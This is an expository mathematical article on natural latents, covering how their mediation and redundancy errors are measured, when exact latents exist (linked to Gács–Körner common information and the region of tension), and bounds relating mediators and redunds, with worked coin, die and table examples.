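# Natural latents: when they exist and how their approximation errors scale

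## What is a natural latent, and how is its error measured?

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain observed data. A natural latent is a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between several observed variables, and whose value can be estimated about as well from any one of them as from all of them together. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea in a series of online posts and then in a paper, *Natural Latents* (2025). They want such latents because two agents that make the same predictions about the observed variables, but have different internal models, could translate the latents from one model into the other.

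### The biased die

The standard example is a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. The two batches of rolls, X1 and X2, are the observables, meaning the random variables whose joint distribution is the starting point. They are dependent, since many sixes in the first batch make many sixes in the second more likely. Let Λ be the bias, that is, the list of probabilities of the six faces. Mediation means that the first batch doesn't help predict the second once Λ is known. Redundancy means that either batch alone gives nearly the same estimate of Λ as both together.

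A latent can easily have one property without the other. The complete record of the first batch mediates trivially, because X1 gives no further information about X2 once X1 is known. But the record includes the order of the rolls, which nobody could recover from the second batch. A single bit that records whether the die favours sixes can usually be recovered from either batch, but most of the dependence between the batches remains after conditioning on it, since a die can favour sixes slightly or heavily and the first batch still helps to distinguish the two.

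A latent that satisfies mediation is called a mediator, and one that satisfies redundancy is called a redund, whether or not it also satisfies the other condition. A mediator must contain everything the observables share but may contain other information too, while a redund contains only shared information but may not contain all of it. A natural latent is both, which is why *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, an introductory post, describes it as "all and only" the shared information.

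*Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that set out the original conditions, defines a latent Λ by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], where X is all the observables together. This distribution is a rule for drawing a value of Λ given X, and the rule may be deterministic or involve chance. For the die, the rule draws a bias from its posterior distribution given the rolls. The bias seems like a physical fact about the die, but the theory doesn't require it to be one. Together, P[X] and the rule fix the joint distribution of X and Λ, so saying that a latent with certain properties exists means that some choice of P[Λ|X] has those properties. Two people can therefore add different latents to the same P[X] and still make the same predictions about the rolls.

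### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

We use three standard quantities to measure how closely a latent satisfies the two properties. All logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

- The entropy H(Y) = −Σ P[y] log P[y] is the average number of bits it takes to specify Y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number it still takes once X is known.
- The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C) is the number of bits that B contributes, on average, to specifying A for someone who already knows C. Without the C, it is the ordinary mutual information I(A;B).
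- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) is the average number of extra bits it costs to encode draws from P with a code designed for Q.

None of these quantities can be negative for variables with finitely many values. The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution, which the MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Information measures* prove from the convexity of x log x. The textbook material *The Basic Inequalities* states as a theorem that conditional mutual information is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. So if either error is zero, the corresponding condition holds exactly.

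### Three ways to write the same errors

Wentworth and Lorell usually write their conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run between variables. Each diagram represents a product with one factor per variable, which is that variable's distribution conditional on the variables whose arrows point to it. The arrows carry no causal meaning here, and they don't imply dependence, so a distribution under which all the variables are independent satisfies every diagram. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the product the diagram represents.

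With two observables there are three conditions:

- Mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2, with error KL(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]).
- The first redundancy condition, X2 → X1 → Λ, with error KL(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[X2] P[X1|X2] P[Λ|X1]). It holds exactly when X2 adds nothing about Λ to what X1 already gives.
- The second redundancy condition, X1 → X2 → Λ, which is the same with X1 and X2 exchanged.

Alfred and Jeremy, in a post of January 2026 on the relation between two kinds of natural latent, write the same errors as conditional mutual informations: I(X1;X2|Λ) for mediation, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) for redundancy. One derivation shows that the two forms agree in all three cases. The product P[X2] P[X1|X2] is just P[X1,X2], which also equals P[X1] P[X2|X1]. So the product for the first redundancy condition is P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ|X1], with X1 in the role that Λ plays in mediation. Each of the three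 products thus has the form P[C] P[A|C] P[B|C], and for any A, B and C:

```
KL( P[A,B,C] ‖ P[C] P[A|C] P[B|C] )
  = E log( P[A,B|C] / (P[A|C] P[B|C]) )     P[C] cancels
  = E log( P[A|B,C] / P[A|C] )              since P[A,B|C] = P[B|C] P[A|B,C]
  = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)
  = I(A;B|C)
```

Here E is the average over the true distribution. Setting C to Λ, X1 and X2 in turn gives the three errors.

The derivation also shows that the mediation and redundancy conditions are symmetric, although their names obscure this. Each of the three variables must mediate between the other two, so the conditions don't identify Λ as the latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post whose main proof turned out to contain an invalid step, suggests using this as a test on data by looking for triples of measured variables in which each mediates between the other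 two.

Some results bound each error separately by ε, and others bound the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. For two observables, if each error is at most ε, the sum is at most 3ε, and any bound on the sum also bounds each error. Units also vary. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately* uses natural logarithms, so its errors are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ratios between errors are the same in both units.

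### How small is a small error?

Suppose a coin's bias Λ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and two batches, X1 and X2, each consist of 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. One redundancy error, I(Λ;X2|X1), is about 0.5 bits, because an estimate of the bias from 2,000 flips is narrower than one from 1,000 by a factor of about √2, and log₂ √2 = 0.5. The other redundancy error is the same, so the total is about 1 bit.

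Larger batches do not reduce this error. Even with a million flips in each batch, the second batch still narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. So the bias, taken to unlimited precision, never becomes an exact natural latent. The same is true of a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities instead of one, and each redundancy error rises to about 2.5 bits.

Whether 1 bit is a small error depends on the errors of the alternatives, so "approximate" is best read as a relative term in this subject. Two trivial latents are always available for comparison. A constant latent has no redundancy error, since it contains no information. Its mediation error is the whole mutual information I(X1;X2), which for two batches of 1,000 flips is about 3.9 bits and grows by half a bit each time the batches double in length. A latent that copies X1 has no mediation error, but its second redundancy error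 is H(X1|X2), here about 720 bits, nearly all of which comes from the unpredictable order of heads and tails. The bias's error of 1 bit is smaller than either, and its advantage over the constant latent increases as the batches grow.

### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

A latent that satisfies the three conditions above, exactly or within a stated error, is a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent satisfies the same mediation condition and stricter redundancy conditions, which require each observable to determine the latent. The errors of these redundancy conditions are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

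In diagrams, Wentworth and Lorell write the first of these as Λ ← X1 → Λ. This needs no new rule, because the two copies of Λ can be treated as variables that always have the same value. If X1 mediates between Λ and itself, then someone who knows X1 learns nothing more from seeing Λ, so X1 must already determine Λ. Setting A = B = Λ and C = X1 in the derivation above gives the error I(Λ;Λ|X1), which equals H(Λ|X1).

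The two kinds of redundancy error differ by a single term:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when both observables are known, and it is the same for the second condition. Since it cannot be negative, every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. The converse fails, and appended noise is the simplest way to see why. Let N be the result of ten fair coin flips that have nothing to do with X1, X2 or Λ, and let the new latent be the pair (Λ,N). The stochastic errors do not move:

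- I(X1;X2|Λ,N) = I(X1;X2|Λ), because N is no help in predicting either observable.
- I(Λ,N;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1), because X2 is no help in predicting N, and likewise with the observables exchanged.

But H(Λ,N|X1) = H(Λ|X1) + H(N), which is 10 bits larger than H(Λ|X1), and a longer string of flips would increase it without limit. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of a coin's bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on April 7, 2033. That pair is exactly as good as the bias alone as a stochastic natural latent over the coin's flips, but it is useless as a deterministic one.

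The noise in a latent can be part of an ordinary quantity, such as temperature. A commenter on the August 2025 post describes a bathroom mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples, each at some temperatures. Given the temperature, the state of the mirror gives no further information about the state of the skin. Given the state of the mirror, the state of the skin adds almost no information about the temperature. But the two together do not determine the temperature to the degree. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent here, and its finer digits act as the noise. Merging its values into two groups, those at which the mirror fogs and those at which it does not, gives a latent that either observation nearly determines. Another commenter noted that the example only works if the mirror and skin change state at roughly the same temperature.

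The same difficulty is extreme for a real-valued bias, which takes infinitely many bits to specify. No finite number of flips can determine them all, so H(Λ|X1) is infinite. When people call the bias of a coin or die a deterministic natural latent, they mean the bias rounded to some reasonable precision. Coarser rounding reduces H(Λ|X1) but leaves more dependence between batches of flips. If we know only that a coin's bias is between 0.5 and 0.6, for example, two batches of its flips still carry information about each other. It is much harder than the definitions suggest to determine whether a good compromise always exists, so that a stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one of comparable error.

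### What "approximately determined" means

X1 approximately determines Λ when H(Λ|X1), the average description length of Λ given X1, is small. If H(Λ|X1) = ε, then the best guess of Λ from X1 is right with probability at least 2^(−ε).

For each value x of X1, let m(x) be the largest of the probabilities P[Λ=λ|X1=x]. The best guess is the value of Λ that attains it, and over all x the guess is right with probability E[m(X1)]. Now, H(Λ|X1=x) is an average of terms log(1/P[λ|x]), and none of these terms is smaller than log(1/m(x)), a quantity known as the min-entropy. So entropy is at least min-entropy for every x. Averaging over x gives

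ε ≥ E[−log m(X1)] ≥ −log E[m(X1)].

The second step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because −log is convex. Rearranging gives E[m(X1)] ≥ 2^(−ε).

An error of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees a correct guess at least 99.3 percent of the time, and an error of 0.1 bits at least 93.3 percent. At 1 bit the guarantee falls to 50 percent, and no better guarantee is possible because Λ might be a fair coin flip that X1 does not reveal. At 10 bits it is less than 0.1 percent, so the bound is useful only when the error is a fraction of a bit.

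A high chance of guessing Λ correctly from X1 does not imply that H(Λ|X1) is low. Suppose that, whatever X1 is, Λ takes one known value with probability 0.99 and is otherwise uniformly distributed over 2^1000 other values. The best guess is right 99 percent of the time, but H(Λ|X1) exceeds 10 bits because each of the rare values takes 1,000 bits to describe. Theorems about natural latents require low conditional entropy, which is the stronger condition.

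### More than two observables

With observables X1, ..., Xn, mediation keeps its form: all of them are independent given Λ. The diagram has an arrow from Λ to each observable, and its error is

KL(P[X,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] ··· P[Xn|Λ]) = H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ).

The right-hand side is called the conditional total correlation. It is the number of bits saved by describing the observables jointly instead of one at a time when Λ is known. For n = 2, it reduces to I(X1;X2|Λ).

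Strong redundancy requires each observable Xi alone to carry as much information about Λ as all n do, while weak redundancy requires this only of each set that leaves out one observable. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the observables except Xi, the stochastic errors for each i are I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xi) in the strong version and I(Λ;Xi|X₋ᵢ) in the weak one. The corresponding deterministic errors are H(Λ|Xi) and H(Λ|X₋ᵢ). With two observables, the versions coincide because leaving one out is the same as keeping one. *Natural Latents: The Math* and *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* use weak redundancy, while Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper uses strong redundancy in its deterministic form, H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

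The two errors differ greatly when the observables are 1,000 single flips of the coin from the earlier example. Together the flips carry about 4.4 bits about the bias, and one flip carries about 0.3, so the strong error is about 4.1 bits, close to the worst it could be. The weak error for each flip is about 0.0007 bits, because dropping one flip out of 1,000 hardly changes the estimate. The bias is therefore a weak natural latent over single flips but far from a strong one. If the same flips are grouped into two batches of 500, the distinction disappears, so which conditions a latent satisfies depends on how the data is divided into observables.

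Many everyday concepts seem to fall between strong and weak redundancy. The discussion under *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of a dog made of atoms. Nobody can recognize a dog from one atom, so strong redundancy fails. But weak redundancy is too weak a condition, because the dog would still be recognizable with a great many atoms removed, not just one.

Weak redundancy also fails if the latent is the exact share of heads among the 1,000 flips instead of the coin's bias. Someone who knows that share and 999 of the flips can work out the last flip by subtraction, so the weak error for each flip rises from 0.0007 bits to about 0.72, the full uncertainty of one flip. Mediation fails for the same reason. *Natural Latents: The Math* works through the same case with a die and warns that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from this issue. The small posterior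 uncertainty about the bias matters because it keeps the latent from encoding the individual flips.

### Two questions

A latent with zero error exists when the joint distribution over the observables satisfies a simple condition. When small errors are allowed, existence depends on whether we ask for a deterministic or a stochastic latent. The central quantity is then C, the smallest constant such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, the best deterministic sum of errors is at most C times the best stochastic sum.

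If such a latent exists, the next question is how much its errors grow under the operations that proofs and applications perform on it. One operation is resampling, which replaces the latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given some of the other variables. Another is coarse-graining, which merges several of its values into one, as with the temperature and the mirror. A third is comparing the latent with other mediators and redunds to see whether it is the smallest mediator and the largest redund. We can also keep the latent and alter the distribution slightly, add observables, or stack latents on top of one another.

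## When does an exact natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent exists when the possible pairs of values of X1 and X2 fall into separate blocks, and X1 and X2 are independent inside each block. The latent is then the block's label, possibly with noise added. Few realistic distributions meet this condition, and a very small change to one that does is enough to break it.

Suppose X1 and X2 take finitely many values, each with positive probability. Their joint distribution forms a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. A cell is possible if its probability is positive. Two possible cells belong to the same block if we can move from one to the other along rows and columns, landing only on possible cells.

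All the possible cells in any row belong to the same block, as do those in any column. So X1 and X2 each determine the block. If J is the block's label, then H(J|X1) = H(J|X2) = 0 in every table. In many tables all the possible cells form a single block, so J is constant.

### The proof

Suppose a latent Λ satisfies both redundancy conditions exactly. The first, I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, means that P[Λ|x1,x2] = P[Λ|x1] in every possible cell. The second means that P[Λ|x1,x2] = P[Λ|x2]. So the distribution of Λ is constant along each row, where x1 is fixed, and down each column, where x2 is fixed. We can reach any cell in a block from any other by moving along rows and columns, so the distribution is the same throughout the block. Λ therefore depends on the observables only through J, and once we know J, Λ gives no further information about X1 or X2.

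Now suppose that Λ also satisfies mediation exactly. Then J does too:

```
0 = I(X1;X2|Λ)
  = I(X1,J;X2|Λ)     X1 determines J
  ≥ I(X1;X2|Λ,J)     chain rule
  = I(X1;X2|J)       given J, Λ is independent of (X1,X2)
```

So X1 and X2 are independent inside each block. Whenever this holds, J is a deterministic natural latent with zero error. An exact stochastic natural latent therefore exists if and only if an exact deterministic one does.

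An exact natural latent is unique up to noise. Because J is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, H(J|Λ) = I(J;J|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. So Λ determines J, and anything else in Λ is noise that is independent of the observables given J.

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* presents the redundancy half of this argument as a graph, with a vertex for each value of X1 or X2 and an edge for each possible pair. The post offered a prize for an approximate version and says that the exact proof does not easily generalize. The difficulty comes from improbable cells. The exact conditions force P[Λ|x1] and P[Λ|x2] to agree in every possible cell, even one with probability 10^(−9). An approximate condition weights each cell by its probability, so a large disagreement in a rare cell adds almost nothing to the error.

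### Checking a table

If X1 and X2 are independent inside a block, every row of the block has positive probability with every column, so the block is a full rectangle. Independence can fail in two ways, which *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) treats as separate cases. Among the four cells where two rows cross two columns, either three are possible and the fourth is not, or all four are possible but the products of the probabilities on the two diagonals differ. An exact natural latent exists if neither happens for any choice of rows and columns.

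*Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) gives an example of the first failure in which each observable has only two values. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability p, the pair (1,0) has probability 1 − 2p, and (0,1) never occurs. For any p strictly between 0 and 1/2, three corners are possible and one is missing, so no exact natural latent exists. At p = 1/2 the observables are always equal, and their common value is an exact natural latent.

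The entropies of the observables do not settle whether an exact latent exists. Here are two tables in which every possible cell has probability 1/8:

```
      two blocks                   ring

      1    2    3    4            1    2    3    4
 1   1/8  1/8   0    0      1    1/8  1/8   0    0
 2   1/8  1/8   0    0      2     0   1/8  1/8   0
 3    0    0   1/8  1/8     3     0    0   1/8  1/8
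 4    0    0   1/8  1/8     4    1/8   0    0   1/8
```

In both tables each observable has an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. In the left-hand table the possible cells form two blocks, {1,2}×{1,2} and {3,4}×{3,4}. X1 and X2 are independent within each block, so the block label is an exact natural latent, and it carries the full bit of mutual information. In the right-hand table the possible cells form a closed ring, which is a single block with holes in it, so there is no exact natural latent.

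Cryptographers know the ring as oblivious transfer, in which one party holds two random bits and the other learns one of them, chosen at random, without the first party finding out which. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that for this distribution, any latent with zero mediation error has redundancy errors totalling at least 1 bit. A copy of X1 achieves this bound, since H(X1|X2) = 1. A latent with some mediation error can do somewhat better. For example, one that names the true cell half the time and each of its two neighbours on the ring a quarter of the time has errors that sum to about 0.75 bits. The ring is still far from having a natural latent, even though its entropies match those of a table that has a perfect one.

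### Moving one percent of the probability

Moving 1% of the probability in the two-block table evenly into the eight empty cells leaves each original cell with probability 0.12375 and gives each of the others 0.00125. Every cell is now possible, so the two blocks merge into one and J is constant. An exact natural latent would then require X1 and X2 to be independent, but they are far from independent. Their mutual information is still 1 − h(0.01) ≈ 0.919 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

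But the old label still works almost perfectly. Let Λ record whether X1 is in {1,2} or in {3,4}. X1 determines Λ, so the first redundancy error is zero. Given Λ, the exact value of X1 doesn't help predict X2, so the mediation error is also zero. The second redundancy error is h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits, because X2 points to the wrong half in 1% of cases.

The table below compares this latent with three others. All errors are in bits. The redundancy errors in the deterministic sum are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

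| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) | Stochastic sum | Deterministic sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.919 | 0 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 1.081 | 1.081 | 1.081 |
| Half that contains X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.091 |

The hidden bit is a fair coin flip that picks one of the two halves. Each observable then independently lands in the chosen half with probability about 99.5%, so the two observables end up in different halves 1% of the time, as the table requires. The hidden bit has a smaller stochastic sum than the half that contains X1, but a larger deterministic sum. So the two definitions agree about when a perfect latent exists, but even a 1% change to the table can make them disagree about which latent is best.

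The label's error grows quickly at first as we move probability into the empty cells. It is 0.011 bits when we move 0.1% of the probability and 0.47 bits when we move 10%. Beyond about 11%, the constant latent has a smaller sum of errors than the label.

More generally, if every pair of values has positive probability, the whole table is one block, and an exact natural latent exists only when X1 and X2 are independent, in which case a constant works. The two batches of coin flips in the previous section are an example. With a uniform prior on the bias, any first batch can occur with any second batch, so no latent is exact, however we round the bias. The same rule applies to the temperature of a gas, Wentworth and Lorell's canonical example. If the temperature is uncertain, a chunk of gas can, with extremely small probability, be in a microscopic state typical of a different temperature. So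 for most distributions of interest, the useful question is how small the errors can be.

### The common part of Gács and Körner

The block label J is about fifty years older than natural latents. Péter Gács and János Körner studied it in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973). They imagined a long run of n independent draws of the pair (X1,X2), with one observer who sees only the X1 values and another who sees only the X2 values. Without communicating, each observer computes a summary of what they saw, and the two summaries must be equal with probability close to 1. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest number of bits per draw that such a summary can contain.

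The observers can always use the sequence of block labels, which gives them H(J) bits per draw, and Gács and Körner proved that the observers cannot do better. Because J is a function of each observable alone, I(X1;X2) = H(J) + I(X1;X2|J). The mutual information therefore exceeds the common information by I(X1;X2|J), the dependence that remains inside the blocks. The two are equal only when this term is zero, which is the condition for an exact natural latent. A commenter under the bounty post noted that its problem generalizes the one Gács and Körner studied.

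The common information of the two-block table is 1 bit, and it falls to zero after the 1% change. The observers still agree about any single label 99% of the time, but they have to agree on the whole summary. If they use the labels of 1,000 draws, their chance of agreeing on all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The theorem also rules out any other summary that holds a fixed number of bits per draw.

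In the original formulation, which measures a summary by its number of possible values, relaxing the demand for near-certain agreement does not help either. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) notes that the answer is the same for any permitted probability of disagreement below 1. This is not true in a later formulation, which measures the summary by its entropy. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) proves a quantitative version of the theorem using hypercontractivity, a family of inequalities about how noise smooths functions of many independent variables.

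The jump from 1 bit to zero bothered people early on. *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (Ahlswede and Körner, 2006; written in 1974) points out that the quantity depends only on which cells of the table are zero, not on the actual probabilities. Aaron Wyner rejected the quantity for that reason and proposed another measure. Ahlswede and Körner in turn did not accept his measure as common information, and argued that asking for the one right notion is meaningless. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) notes that two variables can be highly correlated and still have nothing explicitly in common. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts the Gács–Körner quantity, which is discontinuous, with Wyner's, which varies continuously with the distribution.

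Ahlswede and Körner's manuscript also proves, in different terms, that an exact stochastic natural latent exists if and only if an exact deterministic one does. Its theorem is that Wyner's quantity, the least information that any mediator can carry about the pair (X1,X2), equals the mutual information I(X1;X2) if and only if the Gács–Körner quantity does. The information a mediator carries about the pair is I(X1;X2) plus the mediator's two redundancy errors. Wyner's quantity therefore equals I(X1;X2) exactly when some mediator has no redundancy error and so is an exact stochastic natural latent. The Gács–Körner quantity equals I(X1;X2) exactly when the block label is an exact deterministic natural latent.

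### The region of tension

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran replaced the single number with a three-dimensional region. For a latent Q over the observables X and Y, they define the tension as the triple

(I(Y;Q|X), I(X;Q|Y), I(X;Y|Q)).

These are exactly the two stochastic redundancy errors and the mediation error. The region of tension is the set of triples for which some latent has errors no larger than the corresponding coordinates. The best stochastic sum of errors is therefore the smallest coordinate sum in the region.

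Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran call a pair of observables perfectly resolvable if it has what the natural latents literature calls an exact deterministic natural latent. Their first theorem is that the region contains the origin if and only if the pair is perfectly resolvable. The proof is the block argument above. They apply the region to a problem in cryptography, in which two parties want to draw a pair (X,Y), with one receiving X and the other Y, so that neither learns more about the other's value than their own value reveals. If the pair is perfectly resolvable, one party draws the block label and sends it to the other, and then each privately draws their own value given that label. They show that no other pair can be drawn under this requirement unless the parties start with correlated randomness, even if the protocol only has to be secure up to a vanishing error.

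They also use the 1% example, with a general amount δ in place of 1%. They observe that the common information drops from 1 to 0 as soon as δ is positive, while the region hardly moves. In general, if two joint distributions differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their cells, each error needs to grow by at most

2h(ε) + ε log max(|X|,|Y|),

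where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values. For our table ε is 0.01 and each observable has four values, so the theorem guarantees a latent with each error at most 0.182 bits. The actual latent, with errors of 0, 0 and 0.081 bits, is comfortably within that.

The coordinates can also be interpreted in terms of communication. Suppose a helper sees both sequences and can send each of the two observers a separate message. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that the redundancy errors are the rates, in bits per draw, at which the helper must send information to the two observers, and that the mediation error is the dependence that remains after the observers have agreed on a summary. In the 1% example, the helper can tell the second observer which draws had X1 and X2 in different halves. That list takes h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per draw, and with it both observers know which half contained X1 on every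 draw. If the helper's rates are zero, the observers can agree only on the Gács–Körner common information. So the discontinuity comes from not allowing even a small correction.

#### A positive minimum

The region is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. The proof uses the fact that a latent never needs more than |X||Y| + 2 values to reach any point of the region, so the search for the best latent covers a bounded set. Therefore, for any given table, either an exact natural latent exists or the sum of errors has a positive minimum.

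Csirmaz gives a way to certify that the minimum is positive, using an entropy inequality from earlier work by Makarychev and colleagues. For any latent Λ and any two auxiliary variables U and V,

I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ≥ I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|U) − I(X1;X2|V) − I(U;V).

The left-hand side is the stochastic sum of errors. The right-hand side does not depend on Λ, so any U and V that make it positive give a positive lower bound for every latent. Csirmaz lets U and V be copies of X1 and X2, except that with a small probability both copies replace the value 1 by 2. He shows that, after suitable relabelling, this choice always makes the right-hand side positive when one of the two failures described earlier occurs. But the bound can be very weak. On the 1% table, it is only about four millionths of a bit, while the best sum in the comparison above is 0.070 bits.

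#### Many independent copies

For independent pairs, the regions add. If we observe 1,000 independent draws of (X1,X2), the best stochastic sum of errors for all of them together is exactly 1,000 times the best sum for one. (The coin flips are different, because they share a bias and so are not independent draws.)

Csirmaz uses this scaling to prove the Gács–Körner theorem. Suppose the two observers could agree on a summary with C bits per draw. As a latent over all n draws, the summary has redundancy errors close to zero per draw and a mediation error of about I(X1;X2) − C per draw. The scaling implies that a single draw has a latent with errors at least that small. Because the region is closed, a single draw must also have a latent with redundancy errors of exactly zero and a mediation error of at most I(X1;X2) − C. If the table is a single block, such a latent is independent of the observables,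 so its mediation error is I(X1;X2), and C must be zero.

#### Where noise helps

The region is also convex. Given two latents, we can flip a fair coin to choose between them and record the flip as part of the new latent. Each stochastic error of the new latent is then the average of the two old ones. For deterministic natural latents, the recorded flip also adds a full bit to each redundancy error, because it is noise.

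On the axes, however, where two of the three stochastic errors are exactly zero, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that the smallest possible value of the third is the same whether or not we require the latent to be deterministic. A stochastic latent can therefore beat every deterministic one only if at least two of its errors are positive. In the 1% example, the half that contains X1 and the half that contains X2 each achieve the minimum of 0.081 bits on their axes, and the constant latent achieves the minimum of 0.919 bits on the third. The hidden bit has a smaller sum of stochastic errors than any of these because it splits the error between the two redundancy conditions.

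## Do minimal and maximal latents always exist?

A smallest mediator exists only when a natural latent does. A largest redund always exists if the redundancy must be exact, but it may contain almost nothing of what the observables share. If small redundancy errors are allowed, there may be no largest redund of comparable error. A commenter sketched a counterexample in 2025, and known results about independent copies fill the one gap in the sketch.

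A mediator is minimal if every other mediator determines it, and a redund is maximal if it determines every other redund. These definitions compare latents by which ones determine which others, not by their entropies.

### Mediators determine redunds

Let Λ be a mediator with I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε_med. Let Γ be a redund in the deterministic sense, with H(Γ|X1) and H(Γ|X2) both at most ε_red. Then

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

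Wentworth and Lorell explain the result by treating Λ as the only route by which information can pass between X1 and X2. If both observables reveal Γ, the information about Γ must have gone through Λ, so Λ reveals it too. The proof takes four lines:

```
H(Γ|Λ) = I(Γ;X1|Λ) + H(Γ|Λ,X1)
       ≤ I(Γ,X2;X1|Λ) + H(Γ|X1)
       = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Γ;X1|Λ,X2) + H(Γ|X1)
       ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X2) + H(Γ|X1)
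```

The second line adds X2 to one side of the mutual information, which cannot reduce it, and drops Λ from a condition, which cannot reduce the entropy. The third line is the chain rule. The last line holds because information about Γ cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains in Γ.

The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves the same result with diagrams. Its main tool is the lemma that if X determines Y to within ε, attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram adds at most ε to the diagram's error. Attaching one copy of Γ to X1 and another to X2 in the mediation diagram therefore adds at most 2ε_red. Deleting X1 and X2 then leaves Γ ← Λ → Γ, so Λ determines Γ. An algebraic proof appears in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, along with a remark for readers who object to a joint distribution over the latents of two different models. Almost the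 same derivation works for individual values of the variables if we replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string.

The constants in the inequality cannot be improved. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, Λ is constant, and Γ is the pair (X1,X2). Then ε_med = 0, ε_red = 1, and H(Γ|Λ) = 2 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with the coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Γ is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Γ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so the inequality guarantees that it leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Γ, or 0.058 if we keep the two redundancy errors separate. It actually leaves about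 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the first batch better than a second batch does.

### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

A deterministic natural latent Λ is both a mediator and a redund, so the inequality applies to it in either role. Suppose Λ has mediation error ε_med and redundancy errors of at most ε_red.

- If M is any other mediator, with error δ, then H(Λ|M) ≤ δ + 2ε_red. So Λ is approximately the smallest mediator.
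- If Γ is any other redund, with errors of at most δ, then H(Γ|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2δ. So Λ is approximately the largest redund.

Any two natural latents approximately determine each other, so deterministic natural latents are approximately unique. For example, in the previous section's table with 1% of the probability moved, the hidden bit and the half that contains X1 are different variables, but each leaves only 0.046 bits of uncertainty about the other.

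Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these two properties might lead many different systems to use natural latents. A system that predicts one observable from the other through a narrow channel has reason to send the smallest mediator, and one that must keep working when some of its inputs fail has reason to track the largest redund. They offer this as intuition and prove nothing about which systems learn natural latents.

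#### Latents that contain noise

For stochastic latents, the inequality can't bound H(Γ|Λ), since Γ may contain any amount of noise that Λ does not reveal. It can only bound what Γ tells us about the observables once we know Λ:

I(Γ;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Γ;X2|X1) + I(Γ;X1|X2).

The proof is much the same, but it also requires Λ and Γ to be independent given the observables. This holds if we draw each latent separately from its own distribution, P[Λ|X] or P[Γ|X].

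Without that assumption, the bound can fail completely. Let X1, X2 and Λ be three independent fair bits, and let Γ be 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Λ and Γ are each independent of the observables, so all the errors on the right-hand side are zero. But Λ and Γ together determine whether X1 and X2 are equal, which is one full bit of information. An author's comment under *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* gives this complication as a reason to prefer deterministic latents. Deterministic functions of the observables are always independent given the observables, so deterministic latents don't need the extra assumption.

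### Minimal mediators exist only where natural latents do

A copy of X1 is an exact mediator, and so is a copy of X2. So if every exact mediator determines Λ to within ε, then H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε. If Λ is also a mediator, then it is a deterministic natural latent.

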